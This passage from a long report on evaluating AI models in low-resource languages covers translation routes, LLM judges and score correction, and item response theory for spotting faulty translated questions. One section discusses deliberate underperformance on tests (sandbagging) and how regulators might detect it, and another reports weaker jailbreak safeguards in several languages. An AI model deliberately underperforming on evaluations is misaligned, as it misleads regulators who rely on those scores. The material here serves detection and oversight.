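| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Telugu | 87.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Swahili | 72.4 | 29.6 |

Reasoning in the question's language seems to lower scores more on harder questions. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compared results on school mathematics with results on Danish and five Indian-language versions of GPQA-diamond, another test in the JRC basket. Qwen3-32B lost much more by reasoning in the question's language on GPQA-diamond than on the school problems, although the loss in Danish was smaller. A regulator who measures direct capability only on easy tests may therefore overestimate it.

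Part of the gap reflects how developers train models. Qi and colleagues found that as few as 100 training examples made models stick to the user's language more often, but accuracy still suffered. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which a model received equally large amounts of training to reason in English and in target languages, including Swahili. Goyal and Ray put the gap that remains after such matched training at roughly 2 to 3.5 percent. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) also reports that English had a smaller average advantage after further training, but large differences remained for some combinations of model and language. In high-resource languages, reasoning in English may not be worth the extra tokens, since *EfficientXLang* (2025) finds that strong multilingual models can reason in other languages with fewer tokens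 and little loss of accuracy.

The newest models perform only slightly worse in low-resource languages than in English. Han and colleagues tested models in 12 Southeast Asian languages, using professional translations and instructing the models to reason in the language of the question. The table compares English with the average for eight low-resource languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

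| Model | Mathematics, English | Mathematics, low-resource | Science, English | Science, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 | 49.2 |

For the three leading models, direct and reachable capability must be close on these tests. But the mathematics is grade-school level and nearly saturated, and none of the eight languages is African.

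### Translating the question first

Alhanai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that translating into English helps only if translation errors do less harm than the model's own weakness in the language. Wu and colleagues tested this on MMLU-ProX by having each model translate the questions into English and then solve them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included no worked examples.

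| Language | DeepSeek-V3.1, direct | DeepSeek-V3.1, translating first | Llama 3.3 70B, direct | Llama 3.3 70B, translating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 43.4 | 64.5 | 18.8 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 69.3 | 75.6 | 51.6 | 49.9 |
| Bengali | 75.4 | 78.5 | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| Hindi | 77.9 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 54.5 |
| Chinese | 80.5 | 80.3 | 63.8 | 57.8 |

With translation, DeepSeek-V3.1 gains 21 points in Yoruba and nothing in Chinese. Llama 3.3 70B gains only in Korean and Yoruba and loses points in the other seven languages. Always translating would therefore underrate Llama in most languages, while never translating would underrate both models in Yoruba.

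In Yoruba, translation brings DeepSeek-V3.1 from far below the JRC's 65 percent screen to half a point short of it. Wu and colleagues also found that the model got 70.8 percent of the questions right by at least one of the two routes. That score would pass the screen, but a user could not reach it, because someone who doesn't know the answer cannot tell which route's answer to believe. When they trained software to choose a route for each question, the score was 64.6 percent.

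The gains extend beyond exams. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), machine translation into English raised a Llama model's fact-checking accuracy from 24.7 to 64.2 percent in Greek and from 17.9 to 50.5 percent in Romanian. The Romanian result was still well below the model's 80 percent in English.

Translation errors account for some of the shortfall. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to classify the errors QwQ-32B made on school mathematics problems when it reasoned in English. It attributed 77 percent of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to translation, compared with 30 percent in high-resource ones. A better translator might therefore raise the score further, so a test that uses only the model's own translations gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

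### A minimum protocol

A regulator can avoid most of these problems with a few rules:

- **Routes:** run at least two in each language, one with everything in the language and one with English instructions and translation first. Choose the better route on practice questions and report its score on the others, since picking the higher of two noisy scores exaggerates the result.
- **Token limits:** multiply the English limit by the ratio of tokens in parallel texts, then raise it until the score stops rising.
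- **Failed answers:** count refusals, answers in the wrong language, unfinished answers and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
- **Repeats:** run each test at least three times with the same settings, and run the English version with the same software.

If 8,000 tokens are enough in English, the token rule gives a starting limit of about 56,000 in Lao with GPT-5's tokenizer and 18,400 with Gemini 3 Pro's. A limit set this way is usually higher than the model needs. In all six combinations of model and language that Goyal and Ray examined, the models' answers lengthened by less than the ratio for ordinary text.

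Running a test several times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. For example, five runs of 25 PISA questions still test the model on only 25 questions.

Suppose a regulator gives a model 600 Yoruba questions by the direct route. The model gets 348 right and 150 wrong, runs out of tokens on 72, refuses 12, and answers 18 in another language. It scores 58 percent if every failure counts as wrong, but would score 70 percent if it had got all 72 unfinished questions right. The regulator therefore can't tell whether the model passes a 65 percent screen. With a higher token limit, the model gets 30 of the 72 right, which raises its direct score to 63 percent. It scores 67 percent by the translation route.

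The model therefore passes on reachable capability and fails on direct capability, but neither result is certain, because the margin of error with 600 questions is about 4 points either way. Using the full MMLU-ProX would reduce the margin to about 0.9 points.

The 18 answers in another language count differently on the two measures. A correct answer in English is no use to a nurse who reads only Yoruba, but it still shows that the model could solve the problem. The 12 refusals don't show inability either, and the regulator should check whether the questions touched on a sensitive subject such as virology.

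### Underperformance by a provider

A provider close to the threshold has a reason to score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish training a model to do worse on the tests from running the tests in a way that holds it back. They expect concern for reputation to discourage both, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This deterrent works for well-known English benchmarks but much less well for Wolof ones, because few customers compare Wolof scores.

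Careless testing usually shows in the records, so the regulator should look for many unfinished answers, a score below the level of guessing, an English score below the French one, or very different results from two prompts in the same language. The procedure Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend fixes the style of prompt, the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) and the number of runs, but not the token limit. A provider could follow it exactly and still repeat the DeepSeek-R1 failure, so the regulator should also set the token limit and ask for the raw answers.

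If a provider deliberately tested its model under poor conditions, the regulator could find out by repeating the test. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give the regulator's score precedence if it were substantially better than the provider's using the methods the provider claims to have used. The regulator also has to specify in advance which languages to test and which routes to use, such as testing directly in the language or after translation. Otherwise, a provider could honestly report a direct score in Yoruba for a model that scores 20 points higher after translation.

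Training a model to fail is harder to detect. One sign would be a lower score on public questions than on new private ones of equal difficulty. Leaked questions normally cause the reverse. Another sign would be that the model translates Yoruba questions well and answers them correctly in English, but does far worse in Yoruba than similar models do. Genuine weakness can look the same, so this is only a reason to investigate.

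A score well below chance is stronger evidence if the answers are complete and readable. On 600 questions with ten options each, random guessing should give about 60 correct answers, and fewer than 45 would be unlikely. A model that gets only 20 right is probably recognizing correct answers and avoiding them.

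## Grading answers in the language

Nearly all the scores so far come from questions with one correct letter or number. Software can mark these in Yoruba as easily as in English, as long as it can find the answer in the model's reply. Open answers are harder to mark because someone has to decide whether an explanation is right, and two correct explanations in Yoruba may share almost no words.

A regulator still needs open answers, because a multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer and a real user doesn't. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet et al., 2026) tested the same questions in both formats, in English and in Igbo. On 59 of them, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0 percent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 percent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, scored 97.2 and 26.0 percent. The study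 may exaggerate the gap, because the wrong options were probably easy to rule out (even the small Llama 3.1 8B got 96.3 percent in English) and a single linguist graded all the explanations. But a regulator who saw only the multiple-choice scores would still have badly overestimated these models.

Few people can grade thousands of open-ended answers in Igbo, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge is cheap and fast, but it may be weak in the same languages as the models it grades.

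### The joint testing exercise

An international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that evaluate AI models, ran the largest government test of an LLM judge across languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* (February 2025) gave an initial account of the test and named Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as its leaders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

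The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and reported the results anonymously as Model A and Model B. They started from 699 English prompts in five harm categories:

- jailbreaking, such as attempts to make the model reveal a password (251 prompts)
- privacy (148)
- intellectual property violations (100)
- violent crime (100)
- non-violent crime (100)

They then produced more than 6,000 new translations, so the exercise covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators checked the model's verdicts and overruled those they disagreed with.

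On average, 85.1 percent of Model A's replies and 73.7 percent of Model B's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percent of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable replies to only about half the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, Model A did about 8 points worse in English than in its best other language, and Model B about 14 points worse.

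These results give some support to Claim C (that safeguards adequate in English are adequate in the other language) for ordinary harmful requests, but not for jailbreaks. Even this support is weaker than it looks, because some Telugu replies were so hard to read that annotators could count them as safe although the model had not refused. A model with better Telugu might have given a clear and harmful answer to the same prompt.

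### Where the judge and the annotators disagreed

The judge and the annotators disagreed in more than 5 percent of cases in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Disagreement between judge and annotators |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The largest disagreement was in Japanese, one of the seven languages with the most data in the classification by Joshi and colleagues. Disagreement in Swahili, which has far less data, stayed at or below 5 percent. A regulator therefore cannot predict how well a judge will do in a language from the amount of text available in it.

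The percentages may combine disagreements about whether a reply was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. The French team found that the judge and annotators differed on acceptability in 3 percent of cases and on refusals in 8 percent, for at least two of the three sets of prompts. The detailed Japanese results for 800 replies contain 59 disagreements about acceptability (7.4 percent) and another 159 about whether an acceptable reply was a refusal (19.9 percent). Mistaking one kind of acceptable reply for another matters much less than accepting a harmful one.

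The judge erred most often on replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway, and it accepted many of them. In Farsi, it also missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the reply, although Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation because a blunt no can seem impolite.

The exercise has several limits that affect these figures:

- The results come from one run per language, with some repeat runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin.
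- Telugu and Farsi had one annotator each. Korean had four, who sometimes disagreed substantially or changed their minds.
- The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which probably made them agree with it more often.
- Translation was uneven. The Farsi team translated 248 of the 699 prompts and the Cantonese team 148, with no jailbreak prompts in either language.

The Telugu figure is also poor evidence of how well this judge reads Telugu, because one of the models answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English. The exercise is still good evidence that judges need checking.

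### Judges of knowledge and skill

Deciding whether an answer is correct takes different knowledge from deciding whether it is harmful. Uzor and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 2.0 Flash grade 1,238 explanations from the other seven models. Its scores for language quality exactly matched the linguist's in 90.9 percent of cases. For factual and cultural accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 2, Gemini's scores averaged 0.574 and the linguist's averaged 0.054. Gemini was evidently much better at recognizing good Igbo than at recognizing false statements about Igbo customs.

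Judges can also be too strict. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly scored language-teaching answers higher than GPT-5.2 did, and the two differed more in Yoruba and Zulu than in several other languages. Another newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did well on a narrower task in *WAXAL* (2026), rating how well speech-recognition transcripts preserved the meaning of the correct text. On 99 examples in Akan and Amharic, its scores averaged only 0.03 above native speakers' scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation was 0.71. It had the correct text to compare with, which a judge of open answers may lack.

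According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference answer tend to give credit for wrong answers, but judges that rely on references alone mark correct answers wrong if the references omit them.

Using several LLM judges does not replace human checks. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), pairs of LLM judges agreed on 97.5 to 98.7 percent of short answers in Swahili, more often than in English. But the judges could all be making the same mistakes, which averaging their grades would not remove.

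A model used as a judge should at least give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured this agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The most consistent judge, GPT-4o, reached only 0.54 on one set of yes-or-no judgments and 0.32 on one set of grades.

Researchers don't always check a language model's grading in low-resource languages, where checks are most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use language models to grade answers. In 23 of them, researchers compared the model's grades with human grades or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight had no check, and three of those involved low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

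### Correcting a judged score

If people grade some of the same answers as the judge, a regulator can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the score. This takes two figures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly correct answers that the judge marks correct.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly wrong answers that the judge marks wrong.

The score a judge reports includes correct answers that it recognized and wrong answers that it let through:

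observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for a judge's errors with a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a judge marks 80 percent of a model's Telugu answers correct, and its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it marks correct, is 0.95. If its specificity, the share of wrong answers it marks wrong, is 0.70, the model's true rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77 percent. If its specificity is 0.50, the true rate is 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67 percent. The reported score is 80 percent in both cases, but in the second the model barely clears a 65 percent cutoff.

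An uncorrected judge also makes the language gap look smaller. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both languages, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Suppose a model's true scores are 90 percent in English and 50 percent in Yoruba, a gap of 40 points. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the measured scores would be 88.5 and 62.5 percent, a gap of 26 points. If the judge were more lenient in Yoruba, with a specificity of 0.50 there, the measured Yoruba score would rise to 72.5 percent and the gap would shrink to 16 points, less than half its true size.

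The Japanese results from the joint exercise provide a real example, with replies graded as "acceptable" rather than "correct". Annotators accepted 319 of one model's 400 replies to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property. The judge accepted all 319, a sensitivity of 1.00, but rejected only 41 of the 81 unacceptable replies, a specificity of 0.51. It therefore gave the model a score of 89.8 percent, compared with 79.8 percent from the annotators.

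For the other model, the judge caught 11 of 30 unacceptable replies, a specificity of 0.37. A regulator who used that figure to correct the first model's score would have got 72.0 percent, almost 8 points too low. With only 30 replies, the two specificities may differ only by chance, but the error in the corrected score would be just as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error rates this way assumes the judge behaves the same on every model, and that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it.

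### How many answers people have to grade

The correction is only as precise as the human-graded sample. In a simpler method, which Lee and colleagues call the difference estimator, the regulator takes the judge's score on all the answers and adds the sample average of the human grade minus the judge's grade. If the judge marks 80 percent correct overall, and in the sample people mark 66 percent correct and the judge 79 percent, the estimate is 80 − 13 = 67 percent.

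The table shows roughly how many human-graded answers each method needs for a margin of error of plus or minus 5 points at 95 percent confidence. It assumes that people grade a random sample of the model's answers, and that the judge grades so many that chance hardly affects its average. The sensitivity is 0.95 and the observed score is 80 percent.

| Specificity | True rate | Correction formula | Difference estimator | Human grades alone |
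|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 77% | 310 | 165 | 270 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 870 | 280 | 340 |

With either of these judges, using the correction formula takes more human grades than grading without a judge. At a true rate of 80 percent, the formula saves human grades only if sensitivity and specificity are both above about 0.89. If both are 0.95, it takes about 90 human grades instead of the 250 needed without a judge. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven recent judges was accurate enough to improve on human grading alone on a set of chatbot comparisons, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier set.

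The difference estimator is better when people can grade a random sample from every model. The correction formula lets the regulator reuse the judge's error rates for other models, though the Japanese example illustrates the risk of doing so. Unlike the difference estimator, it also works when the share of correct answers in the human-graded sample differs from the share in the test.

A reasonable plan is to have people grade about 300 random answers for each model in each language, which is enough for a margin of 5 points with either judge in the table. If the estimate is 67 percent and the cutoff is 65, the margin has to be 2 points, which would take about 1,750 answers with the more lenient judge. Error rates from another African language or from English can't replace a sample in Yoruba.

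The human grades have to be reliable too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai law essay 1, 7 and 8 points. For *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in African languages, researchers hired three native speakers of each of six languages as graders, kept them separate from the translators, and used the majority verdict. A regulator should do the same and hide the judge's verdict and the model's name from the graders. To save time, two people can grade each answer and a third can settle disagreements. At five minutes an answer, 300 answers would take the first two graders 50 hours in total.

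### When qualified graders are scarce

In some languages, a regulator may not find three people who know both the language and the subject. The easiest remedy is to ask questions with short answers. Every reference answer in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a factual test in Indian languages, is one to five words long, so software can check whether a reply contains it. The software will reject some correct replies because they use a different spelling or name, but a native speaker who is not a subject expert can quickly review the rejections. The regulator can then save the experts for questions that need an explanation.

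Two people can also share the work of one grader, which is especially useful when grading requires expertise in weapons or cyberattacks as well as the language. A native speaker translates the model's answer literally into English or French, and an expert grades the translation. The translator must preserve the model's mistakes, which is harder than it sounds, so a second speaker should check some of the translations.

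If the regulator can afford a full sample for only one model, it can reuse the judge's error rates for the others after checking a few dozen answers from each. A check that small will reveal only large changes in those rates, so the regulator should prioritize models near the cutoff.

If the regulator has too few human grades to estimate the judge's specificity, it can still report a range. Suppose a few dozen graded answers suggest a sensitivity of about 0.95 and a specificity between 0.50 and 0.70. An observed score of 80 percent then corresponds to a true rate between 67 and 77 percent, before allowing for other sampling error. If the cutoff is 60 percent, the model probably passes and the regulator doesn't need more human grades. If the cutoff is 70 percent, the result is undecided until people grade more answers.

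## Telling a weaker model from a faulty test

A model that scores 80 percent on a test in English and 63 percent on the Yoruba version may be weaker in Yoruba, or the Yoruba questions may be harder. Native speakers can catch many bad translations, but a question can read well and still be harder than the original. The pattern of right and wrong answers offers further evidence. Education researchers have used such patterns for decades to check exams given in different languages, and their methods also work on language models, with some limits.

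### Equal scores and equal ability

A test has measurement invariance if the same score means the same ability in every group that takes it. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes judging AI models by tests designed for people, calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between groups. One weaker form, metric invariance, requires each question to track ability equally closely in every group, but allows a question to be harder in one group than in another.

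A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder in one language than in another for test-takers of equal ability. A lower percentage of right answers in one language does not establish DIF, because the people or models who took the test in that language may have been weaker.

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, faces this problem on a large scale. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025, according to the OECD. National experts review the questions, and statisticians then check the answers separately for each group of students who share a country and test language. Most questions serve as anchor items, which are assumed to be equally hard in all languages and are used to put scores on one scale. If a group's answers to a question don't fit the common difficulty, PISA gives the question a separate difficulty for that group.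 The question still helps measure students in the group, but it no longer helps put their scores on the common scale.

The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* reports that more than 85 percent of the questions in the 2022 mathematics test kept their common values in 115 of 125 groups. But in the reading test in Viet Nam, 34 of 87 questions needed values specific to that country, and the OECD could not establish a strong link to the international scale. A regulator should be prepared to conclude that a Yoruba test also lacks a strong link to the scale used for other languages.

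The risk is greater for languages far from English. *Linguistic Distance and Translation Differential Item Functioning*, which analyzes the international mathematics test TIMSS, reports more DIF between countries further apart in culture and language family.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

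P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both measured in logits. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when ability is one logit above difficulty, and to 88 percent when it is two logits above. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

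Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most likely. Only the difference between θ and b affects this likelihood, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change it. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point.

Larger models add more parameters. The two-parameter model multiplies θ − b by the question's discrimination, a, which sets how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The three-parameter model also includes the chance c that a very weak test-taker guesses right:

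P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

A researcher can look for DIF by estimating each question's difficulty separately in each language and using the anchor items to align the two scales. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 logits in English and 1.0 in Yoruba. A question that moves from 0.5 to 1.3 has shifted by 0.8 logits, as the anchors did, so it shows no DIF. A question that moves from 0.5 to 2.5 has become 2.0 logits harder, which is 1.2 more than the anchors' shift.

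### Checking one question by hand

A regulator can check a single question without IRT software by using the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares test-takers with similar total scores. *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items* (Michaelides, 2008) applied it to questions that a statewide school test had used in two successive years.

In the invented example below, 100 models take a test in English and in Yoruba. The table shows counts of their answers to one question, with the models grouped by total score in each language.

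| Total score | English, right | English, wrong | Yoruba, right | Yoruba, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Middle | 28 | 12 | 18 | 22 |
| High | 36 | 4 | 14 | 6 |

Overall, 74 percent of the models answer correctly in English and 42 percent in Yoruba. Part of that gap arises because fewer models reach the high band in Yoruba. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio removes most of this effect by comparing within each band:

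Σ (English right × Yoruba wrong / band total) ÷ Σ (English wrong × Yoruba right / band total).

The three bands contain 60, 80 and 60 answers. The numerator is 5.0 + 7.7 + 3.6 = 16.3 and the denominator is 1.67 + 2.70 + 0.93 = 5.3, so the ratio is about 3.1. Among models with similar total scores, the odds of a right answer are about three times as high in English.

The shift in logits is the natural logarithm of 3.1, or about 1.12. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American exam organization, counts DIF as moderate to large if it is at least 0.64 logits and significantly above 0.43, according to *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* This question easily meets the first condition but only narrowly meets the second, because its standard error is about 0.32. The true uncertainty is probably different from that figure, because the same models appear in both languages and models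 from one developer tend to make similar mistakes.

The method needs enough models with similar total scores in both languages. If nearly every model scores much lower in Yoruba, the high-scoring band may contain only English results and the low-scoring band only Yoruba ones, leaving no band with results from both languages to compare.

Even a large shift doesn't prove that a question is faulty. Michaelides warns against deleting such questions automatically, because the change may reflect what students have learned. Similarly, a medical question may depend on a Yoruba word that nurses in Ibadan know but most models have not learned.

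Automatic deletion can also determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model gets 378 of 600 Yoruba questions right, or 63 percent, and the cutoff is 65 percent. The check flags 48 questions as unusually hard in Yoruba, of which the model got 10 right. Deleting all 48 raises its score to 368 out of 552, or 66.7 percent. But if native speakers who haven't seen the results find only 20 of the 48 faulty, and the model got 4 of those right, deleting just those 20 gives it 374 out of 580, or 64.5 percent. The regulator should let native speakers decide which questions are faulty, include questions that passed the check among those they review, and delete the faulty ones from the English version as well.

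### DIF in capability tests

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for DIF in two translated capability tests. They gave just over 100 open-weight models 250 school mathematics problems from MGSM in 11 languages and 400 Global MMLU questions in seven. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They compared the remaining questions with their English versions, using a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged questions to 5 percent.

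On average, 48.3 percent of the MGSM questions checked and 31.8 percent of the Global MMLU questions showed significant differential item functioning. On MGSM, the share was highest in Telugu and Swahili, at 63 percent each. On Global MMLU, it was between 21 and 27 percent in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, but 69 percent in Swahili. PISA uses different criteria, but when 39 percent of its reading questions did not fit in Viet Nam, the country's reading results lost their strong link to the international scale.

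Ignoring direction, the average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. Both are far above the 0.64 that ETS treats as moderate to large, although random error inflates this kind of average.

All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may differ for frontier models. Many of these small models probably guessed on the Swahili exam questions. The one-parameter item response model doesn't account for guessing, so it could exaggerate DIF on those questions.

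Discrimination had an average correlation between languages of about 0.10 on both tests, compared with about 0.5 for difficulty, so even metric invariance looks doubtful. Dhar and colleagues recommend using simple models based on difficulty to choose a short set of questions to reuse across languages.

Some of the DIF on MGSM probably comes from faults in its questions and scoring. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that all 11 models they tested did worse in French than in English. GPT-5 scored 97.6 percent in English and 95.2 in Swahili, but only 80.0 in French. One cause was that French can write two thousand as 2.000, which the scoring software read as 2. Better software raised GPT-5's French score to 90.0 percent, and correcting the questions as well raised it to 98.4. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B went from 45.2 to 91.2 percent, mostly because the new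 software could read Bengali numerals.

The French scores looked suspicious because French has plenty of training text. If the same thing had happened only in Wolof, most people would have assumed the model was weaker in that language.

After the corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored within 2 points of their best score in all 11 languages. But the correction method favors that result. Peter and colleagues retranslated questions that most strong models had failed, and repeated the process or reworded the original until models could solve them. An error that made a question easier would have stayed in the test.

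### Separating the model, the question and the language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a multi-group IRT model, which analyzes all languages together. The Stanford researchers studied how often models give safe replies to harmful requests, but the same mathematics can describe right answers to exam questions. For model j, request i and language L,

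P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where

- θ_j is the model's overall level, with English as the reference
- δ_jL is the model's own deficit or advantage in the language
- β_i is the request's difficulty in English
- γ_L is the general difficulty of the language, which is the same for every model and request
- τ_iL is the residual, or how much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict
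- α_i is the request's discrimination

The residual τ is the DIF. In English, δ, γ and τ are all set to zero.

Suppose a model has a level of 2 and a request has a difficulty of 0.5, with a discrimination of 1. The chance of a safe reply in English is σ(1.5), or 82 percent. In Swahili, suppose the model has a deficit of 0.3, the language has a general difficulty of 0.2 and the request has a residual of 1.0. Together these lower the logit from 1.5 to 0, and the chance of a safe reply to 50 percent. The request's residual accounts for two-thirds of that drop in logits, so the regulator should check the request before blaming the model.

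The formula assumes that a request has the same discrimination in every language. That may not hold, since Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination on capability tests barely carries over from one language to another.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models on 315 requests in each of ten languages, including Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. They ran each model at up to four settings of randomness, making 61 configurations, and collected ten replies to each request from each configuration, or 1.9 million in all. GPT-5.2 graded the replies and agreed with two human evaluators on at least 93 percent of a sample.

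Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, and 20 of those belonged to the Grok and DeepSeek families. Configurations of the same model are not independent, so a better count may be 6 of 16 models, which Zhang and colleagues got by using one configuration of each. All models received the same translations, so translation alone is unlikely to explain why some families were least safe in English and others were not.

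They also checked whether bad translations explained the residuals. Automatic measures of translation quality correlated only weakly with τ (about −0.10), accounting for about 1 percent of its variation. *Equivalence in multilanguage mathematics assessment* (Theens, Bergqvist and Österholm, 2023) had a similar result for human test-takers. It found both DIF and differences in wording between the English, German and Swedish versions of PISA mathematics tasks, but no statistical relation between the two.

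Even when the average is 1 percent, a few questions can be badly damaged. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and judged only 40 poor or unintelligible. The poor ones had an average residual of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones. Some had turned a harmful request into a harmless one, so a model could answer the harmless request and still lose marks for safety. Translation errors could easily explain more of the residuals in a test with more poor translations.

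Finally, Zhang and colleagues left out each language in turn, fitted the model on the rest, and predicted results in the omitted language. They measured success with AUC, the chance that the model gives a random safe reply a higher probability of being safe than a random unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their model averaged 0.875 with or without the residual term, because estimating a request's residual in a language requires data from that language.

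That is a good result, but the baselines were weak. Predictors based on averages for the missing language had no data, so they scored 0.5. Predicting from each model's average safety in the other languages scored 0.701. Zhang and colleagues did not try each request's average in the other languages, which might have done much better. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions. A regulator could use such a model to guess which questions will cause trouble in Wolof, but the AUC is not evidence that it would predict the overall Wolof score correctly.

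### Choosing anchor items

Choosing anchors is circular because researchers need questions without DIF to build a common scale, and they need that scale to find those questions. They usually remove questions with DIF in repeated rounds until none of the remaining questions show it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on ten languages and had no questions left.

They used a simpler method to choose 40 anchors. They first kept only the requests that received safe replies between 5 and 95 percent of the time, because a request that almost every model refuses carries little information. For each remaining request, they calculated Lord's χ², which measures how much the request's difficulty and discrimination differ between English and another language. They averaged this over the nine other languages and took the 40 requests with the lowest averages. The statistical model started from a strong assumption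 that the anchors' residuals were close to zero, but still allowed them to differ slightly from it.

They tested the method on simulated data in which they knew which requests had DIF. The table shows the percentage of chosen anchors that had DIF and so should not have been chosen.

| Requests with DIF | Half harder, half easier | All harder |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
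| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

If half the requests are harder in the other language and none are easier, this method does worse than picking anchors at random, because it treats the harder requests as normal and the sound ones as unusually easy.

Translated exams may be close to this one-sided case, because a translation error is more likely to make a question harder than easier. A regulator should therefore choose anchors from questions that native speakers have checked closely, before looking at any scores, and repeat the analysis with a second set of anchors. If the same Yoruba questions stand out both times, the choice of anchors probably isn't the cause.

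The scale also needs regular maintenance. The ADeLe Team points out that an IRT scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, and these change every few months. The team's alternative uses written rubrics to rate how much a question requires each of 18 abilities, such as reasoning and attention. In principle, raters could apply the rubrics separately to the English and Yoruba versions of a question, and a difference in ratings would suggest that the translation changed what the question requires.

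### When every question is harder for every model

If translation makes every question harder by the same amount, no choice of anchors can distinguish the harder test from weaker models. Take a model with an ability of 2 logits and a question with a difficulty of 0. In English, the model has an 88 percent chance of answering correctly. If the Yoruba translation makes every question one logit harder, the chance falls to σ(2 − 1), or 73 percent. If the translation is perfect but every model is one logit weaker in Yoruba, the chance is σ(1 − 0), also 73 percent.

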